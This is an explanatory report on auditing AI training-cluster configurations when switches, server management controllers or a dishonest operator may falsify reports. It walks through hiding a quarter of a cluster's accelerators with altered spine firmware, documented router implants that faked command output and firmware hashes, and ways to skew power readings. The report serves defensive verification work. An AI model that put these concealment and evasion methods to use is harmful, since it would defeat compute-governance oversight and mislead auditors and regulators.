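# Verifying AI training-cluster configurations when network devices may misreport their own state

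## Training clusters, configuration claims and who might falsify them

A training cluster is a group of computers that work together on one AI model. Its configuration consists of its accelerators, network cards and switches, the links between them, and the bandwidth of each link. Anyone who wants to know how much computation went into a model needs this information, since a larger cluster does more work in the same time. Most of it is stored in the switches, which belong to the company whose claims are in question and run software that the company or an intruder can change. Verifying a configuration means determining, independently of what the network devices report, which machines can exchange data with each other.

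The prover operates the cluster and makes claims about it, for instance that a model was trained on 24,576 accelerators for ninety days. The verifier, which may be an auditor, a regulator or another state, checks those claims. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. A mechanism can meet this definition without providing proof.

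### The parts of a cluster

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks; most are graphics processors (GPUs). A server houses several of them, often eight, along with an ordinary processor, memory and network cards. No single accelerator could train a large model in a reasonable time, so engineers spread the work across many. In one common arrangement, data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. Each group uses its share to compute gradients, which are adjustments to the model's parameters. The groups must average their gradients at every step before starting the next, and accelerators sit idle if this takes too long, so the network connecting them needs high bandwidth.

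Short, dedicated connections join the accelerators within a server or rack at very high speed. NVIDIA calls its version NVLink and uses it to join 72 accelerators in its NVL72 rack. The company's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* lists 18 compute trays and 9 NVLink switch trays as the expected contents of each rack. Data travels between racks over a slower network. A network card in each server connects to a leaf switch, which serves a handful of servers. Each leaf switch connects to every switch in a second row, the spines, but not to other leaf switches, so a message between servers on different leaves passes through a leaf, a spine and another leaf. An operator can add servers by adding leaves until the spines run out of ports. Spare spine ports are therefore common in data centres and arouse no suspicion.

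The same building also contains a storage network and an "out-of-band" network for managing the equipment, which NVIDIA's checklist lists separately from the compute network. Engineers call traffic between machines inside a data centre east-west traffic, and traffic between the data centre and the outside world north-south traffic. Gradients in a single-site training run are east-west traffic, so a monitor on the building's internet connection would miss them.

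Inside a switch, the forwarding hardware is a specialised chip that moves packets of data from one port to another. The control software runs on a small computer beside that chip; it works out routes, loads them into the chip and turns ports on and off. People and monitoring programs query the control software through the management interface to learn which ports are active, how much traffic each has carried and what device is at the other end of the cable. The forwarding chip counts the packets, but its counts reach the operator only after the control software has read and formatted them. Someone who alters the code that prepares the answers can therefore remove a port from every list while the chip goes on moving packets through that port at full speed.

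Three terms from computer security come up constantly in this subject:

- Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs it from the moment the power comes on. A switch has several pieces of it. For the NVLink switches alone, NVIDIA's checklist has separate packages for the management controller, the start-up code, the programmable logic and the operating system.
- A hash is a short number computed from a file in such a way that any change to the file should give a different number, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one.
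- A digital signature is a number that the holder of a secret key computes from a message, and that anybody with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows which key signed the message and that the message has not changed since. It does not show that the message is true.

### Why an auditor needs the configuration

The total computation in a training run is a product:

total operations = number of accelerators × useful operations per second on each × seconds of training

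Leaving accelerators out of the count lowers the total by the same proportion. If a developer omits a quarter of them, the total will be a quarter too low, even if the other two figures are accurate.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report from a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe selective reporting, in which a developer supplies measurements for some of its devices and conceals the rest. Tamper-proof meters on every declared chip would not solve this, because their readings would be correct but the total would omit the undeclared chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues therefore treat knowledge of the configuration as necessary for showing that the other measurements are complete.

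Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras so that none can leave unnoticed. But a site may hold many accelerators that answer users' queries and play no part in the training run under audit. Checking how accelerators are connected narrows the count, because one without a fast path to the others could contribute little under current training methods. A connected accelerator may still have stood idle for ninety days or worked on something else, so evidence about connections can establish only an upper bound on how many took part, and the error to fear is setting that bound too low.

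What Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting has the same weakness. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets the verifier check the entries, and then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The argument is sound only if every chip is in the register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules from checking that no undeclared uses exist. It divides the second task into looking for unexplained activity at known data centres and looking for undisclosed data centres. Hidden accelerators at a declared site fall under unexplained activity, and the verifier has the advantage of knowing the site's location.

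Engineers can also estimate a standard language model's training compute by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from) and by about six. This method needs no information about the cluster, so it is a useful cross-check, but the developer also supplies the parameter and token counts.

According to O'Gara and colleagues, no single device has a complete map of a cluster. A server's processor has information about its own local connections but may have none about the cluster's overall shape. Network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. A complete map exists only where management software collects and combines many of these partial reports. O'Gara and colleagues think this software may be the easiest solution when the operator is friendly, since it already gives operators rich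 information. They are much less sure about relying on it when the operator is unfriendly, because it is unclear whether a regulator could mandate such software without creating easy opportunities for tampering, and because clusters differ so much in layout and suppliers that one tool may not fit them all.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an attack that requires altering very few devices. Suppose a developer uses data parallelism to split a training run between two clusters that are supposed to be separate. If a handful of altered devices can carry the averaged gradients between them, the two clusters train one model. Where tampering is possible but expensive, this makes cheating much cheaper. They list this bridge among the ways to get around limits on connection, such as a fixed set of chips that can communicate quickly only among themselves, or an adjustable cap on how many chips may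 connect.

### What the law asks for

State laws now use training compute to decide which AI models they cover. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the statute). Developers of these models have heavier duties if their annual revenue is over $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same compute threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above the threshold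 today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027.

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. A model above 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the date the obligations began to apply.

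Of these rules, the European ones come closest to requiring evidence of configuration. Providers must keep records of how they estimated their compute, and one permitted method works from hardware, for example by tracking GPUs. The other works from the model's architecture, so a provider can document its estimate without describing a cluster. California requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, covering items such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments, but nothing about hardware. However, from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and in doing so it must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify that a model falls under them.

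Illinois's law is the first in the United States to require annual independent third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Most of its provisions will take effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit duty on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work and requires a report on compliance, deviations, internal controls and the auditor's own methods. An auditor might well argue that this access includes network records, but the act does not require the report to cover them. The audit concerns the developer's safety framework and related disclosures, while the compute threshold appears in the act's definitions.

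The act's audit duty applies only to developers that have crossed 10²⁶ operations. If a developer's own count puts all its models below that threshold, the act doesn't require an audit that could reveal an error in the count. This gap matters less for a company that has another model above the threshold, because that company is already subject to the act.

### A cluster with a hidden quarter

In a hypothetical example, a company declares a cluster of 32 identical blocks. Each block has 768 accelerators (96 servers with 8 each), 24 leaf switches and 16 spine switches. Each leaf has 2 links to every spine, so the 24 leaves occupy 48 of the 64 leaf-facing ports on each spine. Another tier of switches connects the blocks.

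The remaining 16 ports on each spine connect to 8 more leaf switches, again with 2 links to each leaf, although the declared configuration lists these ports as empty. The additional leaves connect 32 more servers with a total of 256 accelerators. The altered software on the spines omits the 16 ports from its output.

| | Declared | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|
| Servers per block | 96 | 128 |
| Accelerators per block | 768 | 1,024 |
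| Leaf switches per block | 24 | 32 |
| Spine switches per block | 16 | 16 |
| Leaf-facing ports in use on each spine | 48 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Accelerators in 32 blocks | 24,576 | 32,768 |
| Operations in 90 days | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.02 × 10²⁶ |

The last row assumes that each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of the rated speed of an NVIDIA H100 at 16-bit precision. Over ninety days (7.776 million seconds), one accelerator therefore contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. The declared total is below the American threshold and the true total is just above it. Both totals exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵, so the concealment would not change whether the European presumption applies.

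A real verifier would also have to question the speed. At its full rated speed, even the declared cluster would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in ninety days, so the company's claim to be below the threshold depends on utilisation as much as on the number of accelerators. The example treats speed and duration as agreed so that only the configuration is in dispute.

The arrangement is hard to detect because only the 16 spines have to give false output. The 24 declared leaves in a block can accurately report that each has 2 links to each spine, and the declared servers can report accurately too. The 8 leaves whose reports would contradict the spines appear on no list, so management software that maps the network from all declared devices gets a complete and consistent picture of 768 accelerators. Comparing neighbour lists alone would find no mismatch. Some traces may survive elsewhere.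 For instance, the declared leaves' forwarding tables could hold routes to the hidden servers, unless one general route covers everything beyond the spines.

### Who might falsify a configuration

If an outside intruder has altered one or more network devices without the operator's knowledge, the operator is a victim along with the auditor, and both have an interest in the truth. The example needs an adjustment to fit this adversary, because no intruder could install the 8,192 concealed accelerators unnoticed when they need racks, cooling and megawatts of electricity. But an intruder could exploit machines that the operator already owns. Suppose the 256 extra accelerators in each block are in the hall for some other purpose, with their cables in place and their ports supposedly disabled. Altered spine software could join them to the training run while still showing the ports as off.

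A dishonest operator alters its own devices. It owns the building, employs the technicians, keeps the purchase records, has physical access to all the hardware and has time to prepare for a visit. Much of the verification literature concerns even stronger adversaries. Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states will try to subvert verification, and Baker and colleagues look for methods that remain effective against states determined to conceal violations. A company facing a domestic audit will usually have fewer resources and more to fear from a whistleblower, so a method too weak for a treaty may still be adequate for a state law.

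The simplest check in the example is to count the cables at a spine switch, but its reliability depends on who does the counting and who controls the site. If an intruder altered the software, the operator's own technician can find the discrepancy by counting 64 cables to leaf switches where the management screen lists 48 active ports. If the operator is dishonest, the same technician can count 64 and write down 48. Sending the verifier's own inspector is better, but the operator could still choose which hall the inspector enters, or unplug the hidden leaf switches the night before.

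Comparing devices can likewise expose an intruder who has altered the spine switches but not the servers, but an operator can alter both until they agree. Electricity bills and delivery notes are good evidence against an intruder, who cannot rewrite them, but weak evidence against the operator that files them, unless the verifier obtains copies from the power utility or the manufacturer.

A supplier can help either adversary, knowingly or not. An intruder who breaks into a switch manufacturer's systems might insert altered code into an official update, which an honest operator then installs. A state that operates clusters might influence a company that makes switches. In both cases the altered firmware carries the manufacturer's valid signature, and its hash matches the published value because the manufacturer computed that value from the altered file. Baker and colleagues name untrusted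 suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification features built into AI chips, and the same problem applies to switches. A verifier who checks firmware against the manufacturer's reference can catch an operator acting alone, but can't detect changes made before the manufacturer signed and hashed the file.

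## What a switch says about itself, and how the answer can be false

A self-report is any statement about a device that the device's own software produces. Examples include the list of ports on an administrator's screen, the traffic counters, the logs, the table of neighbours and any hash that the device computes of its own firmware. A statement is still a self-report however it reaches the reader. An encrypted connection prevents anyone from altering an answer in transit, but it doesn't stop the switch's software from sending a false one. Logs that a switch sends to a separate server are self-reports too, but someone who alters the switch today can't use it to rewrite the entries that a well-protected server stored last month.

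The definition does not cover a leaf switch's report about the spine switch at the other end of its cable, because different software produces that report. A dishonest operator can still alter both kinds of report.

### From the command line to the chip and back

Suppose an auditor logs in to a spine switch in the example cluster and types a command that lists its ports and neighbours. Details differ between manufacturers, but the request typically depends on four layers:

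1. The command-line program interprets the typed command, checks the user's permissions and requests the port records from the management software.
2. The management software keeps those records in tables in the switch's memory. They include each port's name, whether it is on, its speed, its byte counts and the name of the neighbour.
3. The driver, which is the software that communicates with the forwarding chip, keeps the tables current. It reads the chip's registers (small stores of numbers inside the chip) at short intervals or whenever a link changes.
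4. The forwarding chip detects whether a signal is arriving at each port and counts the packets.

The answer comes back up the same way. The driver copies numbers from the chip into the tables, the management software picks out the relevant records, and the command-line program formats them as text, which is all the auditor sees.

Altered code in the command-line program can delete 16 lines before they reach the screen. This takes the least work, but any other program that reads the same tables will still find all 64 leaf-facing ports. Altered code in the management software can return only 48 records to every program that requests them. But the routing software needs the other 16 records to send traffic to the hidden leaves, so the switch must keep a complete version for its own use and a shortened one for anyone who asks. Altering the driver, one layer down, creates the same problem.

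The forwarding chip is the hardest part to alter because the manufacturer fixes most of its logic in silicon. This is little help to the auditor, who can normally read the chip's registers only through the driver.

### Monitoring protocols and neighbour discovery

Operators usually monitor hundreds of switches from servers instead of typing commands into each one. These servers commonly use the Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP). The server requests numbered items, and a small program on the switch looks them up. With streaming telemetry, the switch sends its counters every few seconds without waiting for a request. Both methods normally get their values from the management software or the driver. If the command line, SNMP and the streamed counters all give 48 ports, the auditor can rule out an alteration confined to the command-line program. The agreement shows little else, because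 a single alteration deeper in the switch's software would change all three.

Neighbour discovery involves two devices, but either can make the result false. In the standard protocol, LLDP, the control software on each device regularly sends a short message through every active port with the device's name and the port's number. The device at the other end records the message without forwarding it. Software on the receiving switch writes the neighbour table and can leave entries out. Basic LLDP also does not authenticate names, so a device can announce any name its owner chooses. In the example, the altered spines could list the 16 ports as links to storage servers instead of as empty. This might be the better disguise, since it would also explain the cables to a visitor.

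Protocols that do authenticate neighbours can also fail. In 2026 the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, reported that attackers had exploited a previously unknown flaw in Cisco's system for managing links between an organisation's sites. They introduced a "malicious rogue peer" and gained authenticated access to the network.

Many AI clusters use InfiniBand, a type of network that is mapped by one program, the subnet manager. It sends a probe to the nearest switch, which replies with its number of ports and the state of each. The manager then sends more probes through the active ports until it finds no new devices. Afterwards it gives every device an address and loads routes into every switch. Hiding machines from this process is harder than hiding them from LLDP, because a machine without an address or a route can't communicate.

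Firmware in the switch answers each of the subnet manager's probes. If the firmware reports a port as "down", the manager will not probe beyond it. An intruder who hid machines this way would have to supply them with addresses and routes by some other means, which is a great deal of extra work. A dishonest operator has a much simpler option because it controls the subnet manager. It can let the manager map all 1,024 accelerators in a block, then delete 256 of them from the copy it gives the auditor.

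### What attackers have hidden, and how investigators noticed

Cisco equipment appears in most of the documented cases. *Cisco IOS Software Integrity Assurance*, the company's guide to checking routers that run its IOS operating system, warns that sophisticated malware could modify the output of commands that would normally reveal it. Cisco adds that a device may be compromised even if none of the guide's checks finds anything.

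Until 2015, many people in the industry regarded altered router firmware as a mostly theoretical danger. That September, *SYNful Knock* (Hau, Lee and Homan, 2015) described altered firmware on 14 Cisco routers in Ukraine, the Philippines, Mexico and India. The attackers had overwritten existing functions with their own code to keep the firmware file at its original size. Even so, one ordinary command produced visibly strange output, and another showed that normally read-only memory had become writable.

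When Cisco confirmed the case, it said that the attack exploited no flaw in its products and required valid administrator credentials or physical access. A dishonest operator already has both, without having to break in as an intruder would.

Later attackers interfered with the answers themselves. CISA's *People's Republic of China-Linked Cyber Actors Hide in Router Firmware*, a joint advisory from American and Japanese agencies issued in September 2023, describes how a hacking group called BlackTech replaced the firmware on some Cisco routers and bypassed their logging. The group also installed rules that removed lines containing certain text from the output of legitimate commands and blocked other commands an investigator might have used.

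The agencies recommend checking stored files and memory regularly, and watching for unexpected firmware downloads, reboots and traffic addressed to the router. They consider searching for known features of this backdoor less reliable, because BlackTech could easily change those features.

Trend Micro's *Operation Zero Disco* describes a similar attack on switches in 2025. The attackers installed a rootkit, which is malware that hides inside an operating system, on Cisco's 9400 and 9300 series and the older 3750G. It could hide chosen accounts, scripts and access rules from the displayed configuration, and reset the time of the last change so the configuration appeared never to have changed. Part of Trend Micro's evidence came from captured network traffic. The company knew of no universal automated tool that could reliably determine whether a switch was affected, and advised owners to ask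 Cisco for a low-level investigation.

The closest match to a hidden port is a 2026 case in which the security firm Sygnia investigated routers that a group called Fire Ant had compromised. According to Xakep's *Китайская группировка Fire Ant использует маршрутизаторы Cisco для шпионажа* (2026), one piece of malware filtered the logs to hide a tunnel, a virtual link that carries traffic between two devices across an existing network. Another added a filter to the administrators' display commands to hide the tunnel's configuration.

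ThaiCERT's *Fire Ant Uses Cisco IOS XR Routers to Capture Traffic* (2026) says that investigators first noticed a running tunnel that appeared in neither the router's configuration nor its change history. The attackers had removed the tunnel from the records, but the router still produced accurate information about its activity.

Evidence from outside the device exposed another implant, Firestarter, in 2026. CyberScoop reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found it on a federal agency's Cisco firewall after network monitoring revealed suspicious connections. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence division, suggests checking the device for two file names and a process name, but calls these indicators "somewhat brittle". The process check runs a command on the suspect firewall, so its result is a self-report.

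These attackers hid accounts, log entries, configuration lines and a tunnel. None of the reports describes a hidden physical port, so the example cluster goes beyond them. The difference is small, because deleting a port from a list requires the same kind of filtering as deleting a tunnel, though hiding a port consistently from every table would take more work than any one of these filters.

### Hashes that a device computes of its own software

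A switch can compute the hash of its own firmware for an auditor to compare with the manufacturer's published value. A match doesn't guarantee that the switch hashed the right input, or hashed anything at all, because the correct value is public and altered software can print it.

It also matters which copy of the firmware the switch hashes. A switch keeps its firmware as a file in permanent storage. When it starts, it loads a copy into working memory, and that copy controls the switch. If somebody changes only the copy in memory, a properly computed hash of the file will still match the expected value.

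Cisco describes two malware samples from 2013 that changed the running memory of its 7600 series routers without changing the stored file. Cisco says image validation would not have detected either. Engineers found one of them only because they were investigating crashes in line cards, the plug-in boards that hold a router's ports. A restart would have removed both. Malware that Cisco discovered in late 2014 survived restarts by altering the start-up code, which then changed the running software after each restart. It also survived firmware upgrades, again without changing the stored file.

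Cisco's guide therefore has separate procedures for the file and for the program code in memory. An auditor can have the switch compute the hash, or export the data and hash it on another machine.

| What the auditor checks | Where the hash is computed | How a false result can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Stored firmware file | On the switch | Altered software prints the published hash, or only the running copy has changed |
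| Stored firmware file, after export | On the auditor's computer | The switch sends a clean file, or only the running copy has changed |
| Program code in memory | On the switch | Altered software prints the hash of clean code |
| Program code in memory, after export | On the auditor's computer | The switch sends clean code in place of the running code |

Moving the calculation to the auditor's computer removes one opportunity for deception, but software on the switch still controls which bytes are sent. Cisco acknowledges this problem for each of its memory checks, noting that the export methods rely on a dumping or copying process that may be compromised and that the same is true of the onboard hash command.

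*RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), a report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes malware that attackers used to exploit this weakness on Cisco ASA firewalls. When an administrator requested the hash of the program code in memory, LINE VIPER returned the hash of the legitimate firmware's code, in whichever of the command's two hash formats the administrator chose. If the administrator tried to copy the code off the device or save the whole contents of memory (a core dump), the firewall restarted instead. The affected firewalls were old models without secure boot, which checks the start-up software's signature, but the firmware versions that NCSC examined were fully patched at the time.

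The restart was itself suspicious, because NCSC advises that a firewall that restarts without producing a core dump may have been running LINE VIPER. A second attempt to produce a dump may succeed, and investigators can then search it for RayInitiator, the malware that sits in the start-up code and loads LINE VIPER. NCSC's script searches the dump for a changed entry in a data table. A hash of the program code would not cover that table, so even a correctly computed hash could fail to reveal the change.

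The same limit applies to Cisco's method for IOS. In the guide's example, the program code occupies 67 megabytes of a 201-megabyte main memory region. The rest includes data that changes as the router runs, so it has no single correct hash. Some newer versions also move the code to a different address at each start to make attacks harder, which can change parts of the code itself. The hash may then differ between two clean routers, making the check unreliable.

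Even a perfect comparison with the manufacturer's own hash cannot reveal malicious code that was already in the firmware when the manufacturer computed the hash. Tom's Hardware's *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide* reports that the security firm VulnCheck found a remote-control program, disguised as a normal system process, in the firmware of 20 router models from one manufacturer. These small routers are very different from the switches in a training cluster, but they are a real instance of this supplier problem.

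### Why more questions may not help

The difficulty with hashes applies more generally. If altered code controls every output that reaches the verifier, and can compute what an unaltered switch with the declared configuration would output, then the altered switch can answer every question exactly as the unaltered one would. The verifier then cannot tell them apart with ordinary questions, however many it asks.

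The effect on an auditor's beliefs follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after the answers = odds before × P(these answers if ports are hidden) ÷ P(these answers if none are)

If an altered switch imitates an unaltered one perfectly, both are equally likely to give any answer, so no number of questions changes the auditor's odds. Real implants are imperfect, so the answers carry some information. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance of hidden ports and has questions that would expose half of all altered switches and never raise a false alarm. A clean result reduces the probability to (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9), or about 5%. Asking the same questions of the other 511 spine switches in the example cluster adds almost nothing if all 512 run the same altered code.

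The premise about control over outputs is the weaker of the two in practice. Fire Ant's malware controlled some of the router's outputs but not others. A switch also has outputs other than its reports, mainly the traffic it forwards, and it can't falsify these freely while still doing its job. Network monitoring could expose Firestarter through that traffic. Altered code on the main processor may also not control any separate chip in the switch that runs its own software, or old entries already stored on a log server.

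Altered code can easily give the right answer when asked for a list of ports, since it needs only a stored template with 48 active entries. Hashes take slightly more effort, because an auditor could send a fresh random number and ask for the hash of that number followed by the program code, which would make any stored hash useless. The altered switch could still answer correctly by keeping a clean copy of the code, which would take 67 megabytes in Cisco's example, and computing the hash from that.

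A question can defeat the imitation only if answering it requires something the altered switch lacks, such as a secret key that the main software can't read, or enough memory or speed to answer within a deadline. Signed boot records and timed challenges, both forms of attestation, are attempts to ask such questions. In the argument, an "ordinary" question is one that requires nothing the altered switch lacks.

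The documented cases include only implants that somebody discovered. An implant with no visible flaws would not be among them, so the cases do not show that implants are usually detectable. Attackers also correct their errors. NCSC notes that LINE DANCER, an earlier tool from the same line of malware, switched off logging altogether, which was easier to notice than LINE VIPER's suppression of selected messages. LINE DANCER also left a visible split in the firewall's memory listing, which LINE VIPER does not.

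A dishonest operator can also buy the same model of switch, try the auditor's questions in advance and correct whatever looks wrong. It may not need altered firmware, because it controls the management network and could connect the auditor's session to a second switch of the same model, with unaltered software and only 48 cables to leaf switches. All the answers, including the hash of the switch's memory, would be true of that second switch.

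### The sixteen hidden ports

In the example, each altered spine has to hide traces of 16 ports across several records, as well as delete 16 lines from a list. Its hardware inventory may show a cable module in each port, with a serial number. Its logs may record when those links came up, and its forwarding table needs routes to the hidden servers. An altered spine that hides the ports but leaves the modules in the inventory has the same kind of flaw that exposed Fire Ant. Looking for such mismatches takes an auditor little effort. It makes sense to request obscure listings along with the usual ones, because a filter written for common commands may not cover the rest.

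Traffic counters are of limited help in detecting hidden ports. Packets that enter a switch normally leave it, so the totals for the visible ports become unbalanced only if the hidden ports send out more or less traffic than they take in. When accelerators average their gradients, each sends about as much as it receives, so the traffic going to the hidden leaves roughly equals the traffic coming back, and the visible totals still balance.

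Traffic per accelerator is also almost no help in detecting extra accelerators, at least with one common method of averaging gradients. In a ring all-reduce, accelerators pass pieces of the gradients around a ring, and each of N accelerators sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the full set of gradients. That is 1.9974 times for a ring of 768 accelerators and 1.9980 times for a ring of 1,024, a difference of about 0.03%. Accurate counters on the declared leaves could therefore show nearly the same traffic whether or not the extra accelerators took part.

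An auditor might learn more by replacing a switch's software than by querying it. According to Cisco, installing a known good image removes SYNful Knock. If the auditor supplied clean firmware for a spine and watched it restart, the new software should detect signals on 16 ports that the declared configuration lists as empty. The method would fail if the start-up code contained malware as persistent as the 2014 malware, or if the operator could disconnect the hidden leaves before the restart. The auditor would also have to do it during the training run, when disconnecting those leaves would disrupt the operator's work. Each spine carries about a sixteenth of the traffic between leaves in its block, so restarting one at a time would slow the run without necessarily stopping it.

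## Out-of-band telemetry and what makes a measurement independent

Out-of-band telemetry consists of readings sent over a cluster's separate management network, which still works when the main network fails. The term can mislead an auditor because it describes the network that carries a reading, not the device that produced it. Readings that an altered spine switch sends through its management port are still self-reports. An auditor can get a separate source by clamping a current sensor around a power cable, even if the sensor's readings travel over the operator's network.

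### Three questions about a reading

An auditor can sort readings by asking three things about each:

- Who produces it? This is whoever controls the device that turns a physical quantity into a number, including the device's software.
- Who carries it? Anyone who controls a cable, server or database between the sensor and the auditor can drop readings, and can change any that lack a signature.
- Who signs it? If the sensor signs each reading with a key that the carrier doesn't have, the auditor can detect changes made on the way. The signed message also needs a time or a fresh random number, or the carrier could replay yesterday's reading.

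A measurement is independent of a party if nothing that party controls produces, carries or signs it. In practice, an untrusted carrier can be acceptable if the verifier's own sensor signs the readings, because the carrier could then only withhold them, and the verifier would notice that they were missing.

The table applies the questions to readings a data centre normally has. It distinguishes an intruder who has altered only the switches from an operator who controls the whole building.

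| Reading | Producer | Carrier | Signer | Independent of the intruder? | Independent of the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a switch's management port | Switch software | Management network | The switch, if anyone | No | No |
| Sensor data from a server's management controller | Controller firmware | Management network | The controller, if anyone | Yes | No |
| Traffic counters on an accelerator's network card | Card firmware | Server software | Usually nobody | Yes | No |
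| Light received by a switch's optical module | Sensor in the module | Switch software | Usually nobody | No | No |
| Rack power | Rack meter | Operator's network | Usually nobody | Yes | Only if the verifier owns and reads the meter |
| Site power | Utility's meter | Utility | Utility | Yes | Yes, for the feeds it covers |
| Heat leaving in cooling water | Flow and temperature sensors | Building control system | Usually nobody | Yes | Only if the verifier owns and reads the sensors |

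Whether a measurement is independent depends on how it reaches the auditor as well as on what produces it, as optical modules show. These plug-in parts convert electrical signals to light and back, and many measure the strength of the incoming light. In the example cluster, the modules in the 16 hidden ports of each spine receive light from the hidden leaves, and nobody has altered the modules. But the auditor normally gets their readings through the switch's software, which can discard them. A light meter held to the end of the fibre would avoid that software. Even then, the light would show only that the link is up, because the laser usually keeps transmitting when there is no data to send.

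Network-card counters come from firmware that an intruder in the switches doesn't control, so an honest operator can compare them with the switches' counts. But the counters in the declared servers, like those in the leaf switches, would hardly change if the hidden accelerators took part, and nobody reads the counters in the hidden servers.

Independence also doesn't guarantee coverage. The verifier's own meter can be accurate but attached to the wrong cable, or to only one of two cables.

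### Management controllers

Many of a server's out-of-band readings come from its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the main circuit board. BMCs have their own operating system and network interfaces and answer over the network even when the server is off, according to *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, a conference notice from the security company runZero. Administrators use them to check temperatures, power draw and installed parts, and to repair servers that won't start. A single login gives access to the keyboard and screen, the disk the server starts from, the power switch and firmware updates (Moore, *Lights Out*, 2026).

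Because a BMC runs separate software, it can expose an intruder who has altered only the server's operating system. But the BMC may be less independent of the server than it appears. Moore points out that a BMC can share the server's Ethernet port, and therefore its cable. Programs on the server can also contact the BMC from inside the machine. Cloudflare restricts which programs may do this and keeps its management networks closed to the outside.

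The same powers make BMCs attractive to attackers. The flaw CVE-2024-54085 affected MegaRAC, BMC firmware from AMI that many server makers use. When CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers have exploited, researchers at the firmware-security firm Eclypsium searched the list and found no earlier BMC flaw. Aggregoctt's *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, a summary of press coverage, names Nvidia and Supermicro among the makers that use the affected products and says that no details of the attacks were public.

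In 2025 the security firm Binarly disclosed two flaws in how Supermicro's controllers check that new firmware is genuine, according to Particle.news' *New Supermicro BMC Flaws Let Malicious Firmware Evade Verification*. Both could make a controller accept crafted firmware. One bypassed a fix that Supermicro had released that January. The other could defeat the controller's root of trust, the component that the rest of the check must trust.

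In August 2026, Moore presented more than a dozen further flaws in controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Huawei, Lenovo, Dell and others, according to TechSpot. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* adds OpenBMC, open-source controller firmware, to the affected products. runZero also scanned more than 140,000 devices and found that three-quarters of those reachable from the internet through IPMI, the usual management protocol, leaked passwords and system data. This proportion probably overstates the exposure of a large AI cluster, because a careful operator would keep its controllers off the internet.

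Someone who controls a BMC's firmware can falsify whatever the BMC reports, including the server's power draw, temperature, on/off state, installed accelerators and firmware version. In the example, the BMCs of the 32 hidden servers in a block could report that the machines are off. None of these accounts describes an attacker faking sensor readings, so the capability is inferred from control of the firmware.

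The signature check on new firmware normally prevents even a server's owner from installing an altered version, but flaws like Supermicro's let a dishonest operator bypass it. The operator may not need these flaws, since it also runs the computers that collect the BMCs' readings and could edit the numbers there.

### Checking the electricity supply

Servers need electricity, which someone other than the operator often supplies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that facilities already meter their power and that the readings can serve as a rough proxy for computation.

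Suppose each server in the example draws 10 kW at full load, and cooling and electrical losses add 20%. The 10 kW figure is plausible for a server with eight H100s, because the GPUs alone can use 5.6 kW and the processors, memory, network cards and fans add to that.

| | Declared | Actual | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Servers in one block | 960 kW | 1,280 kW | 320 kW |
| Servers in 32 blocks | 30.7 MW | 41.0 MW | 10.2 MW |
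| Whole site, with cooling and losses | 36.9 MW | 49.2 MW | 12.3 MW |

A meter on the main feed with a 1% error would be off by less than 0.5 MW, so it could easily detect a difference of 12.3 MW. To attribute that difference to wasteful cooling, the operator would have to claim an overhead of 60% instead of 20%. The main difficulty is that the operator has several other ways to make the reading fit its declaration, even if the meter is accurate.

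Large sites often have more than one grid connection for reliability. The verifier must meter all of them, and a utility's records for one account will not show power bought through another.

On-site generators or gas turbines can supply power that never passes through the utility's meter. Running the hidden servers for ninety days takes about 22 GWh. Diesel generators produce roughly 4 kWh of electricity per litre, so they would need about 5.5 million litres, which would be hard to deliver unnoticed. A gas pipeline is less conspicuous, but the gas supplier also meters what it delivers. Batteries can't hide the power use, because they would have to hold all 22 GWh at the start or recharge through the utility's meter.

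**Lower power per server.** If all 128 servers in a block draw 7.5 kW, the block uses 960 kW, exactly what 96 servers use at 10 kW. To find the largest number of servers that a reading allows, the verifier must therefore divide by the lowest power at which a server could still do useful work:

maximum number of working servers = measured server power ÷ minimum power per working server

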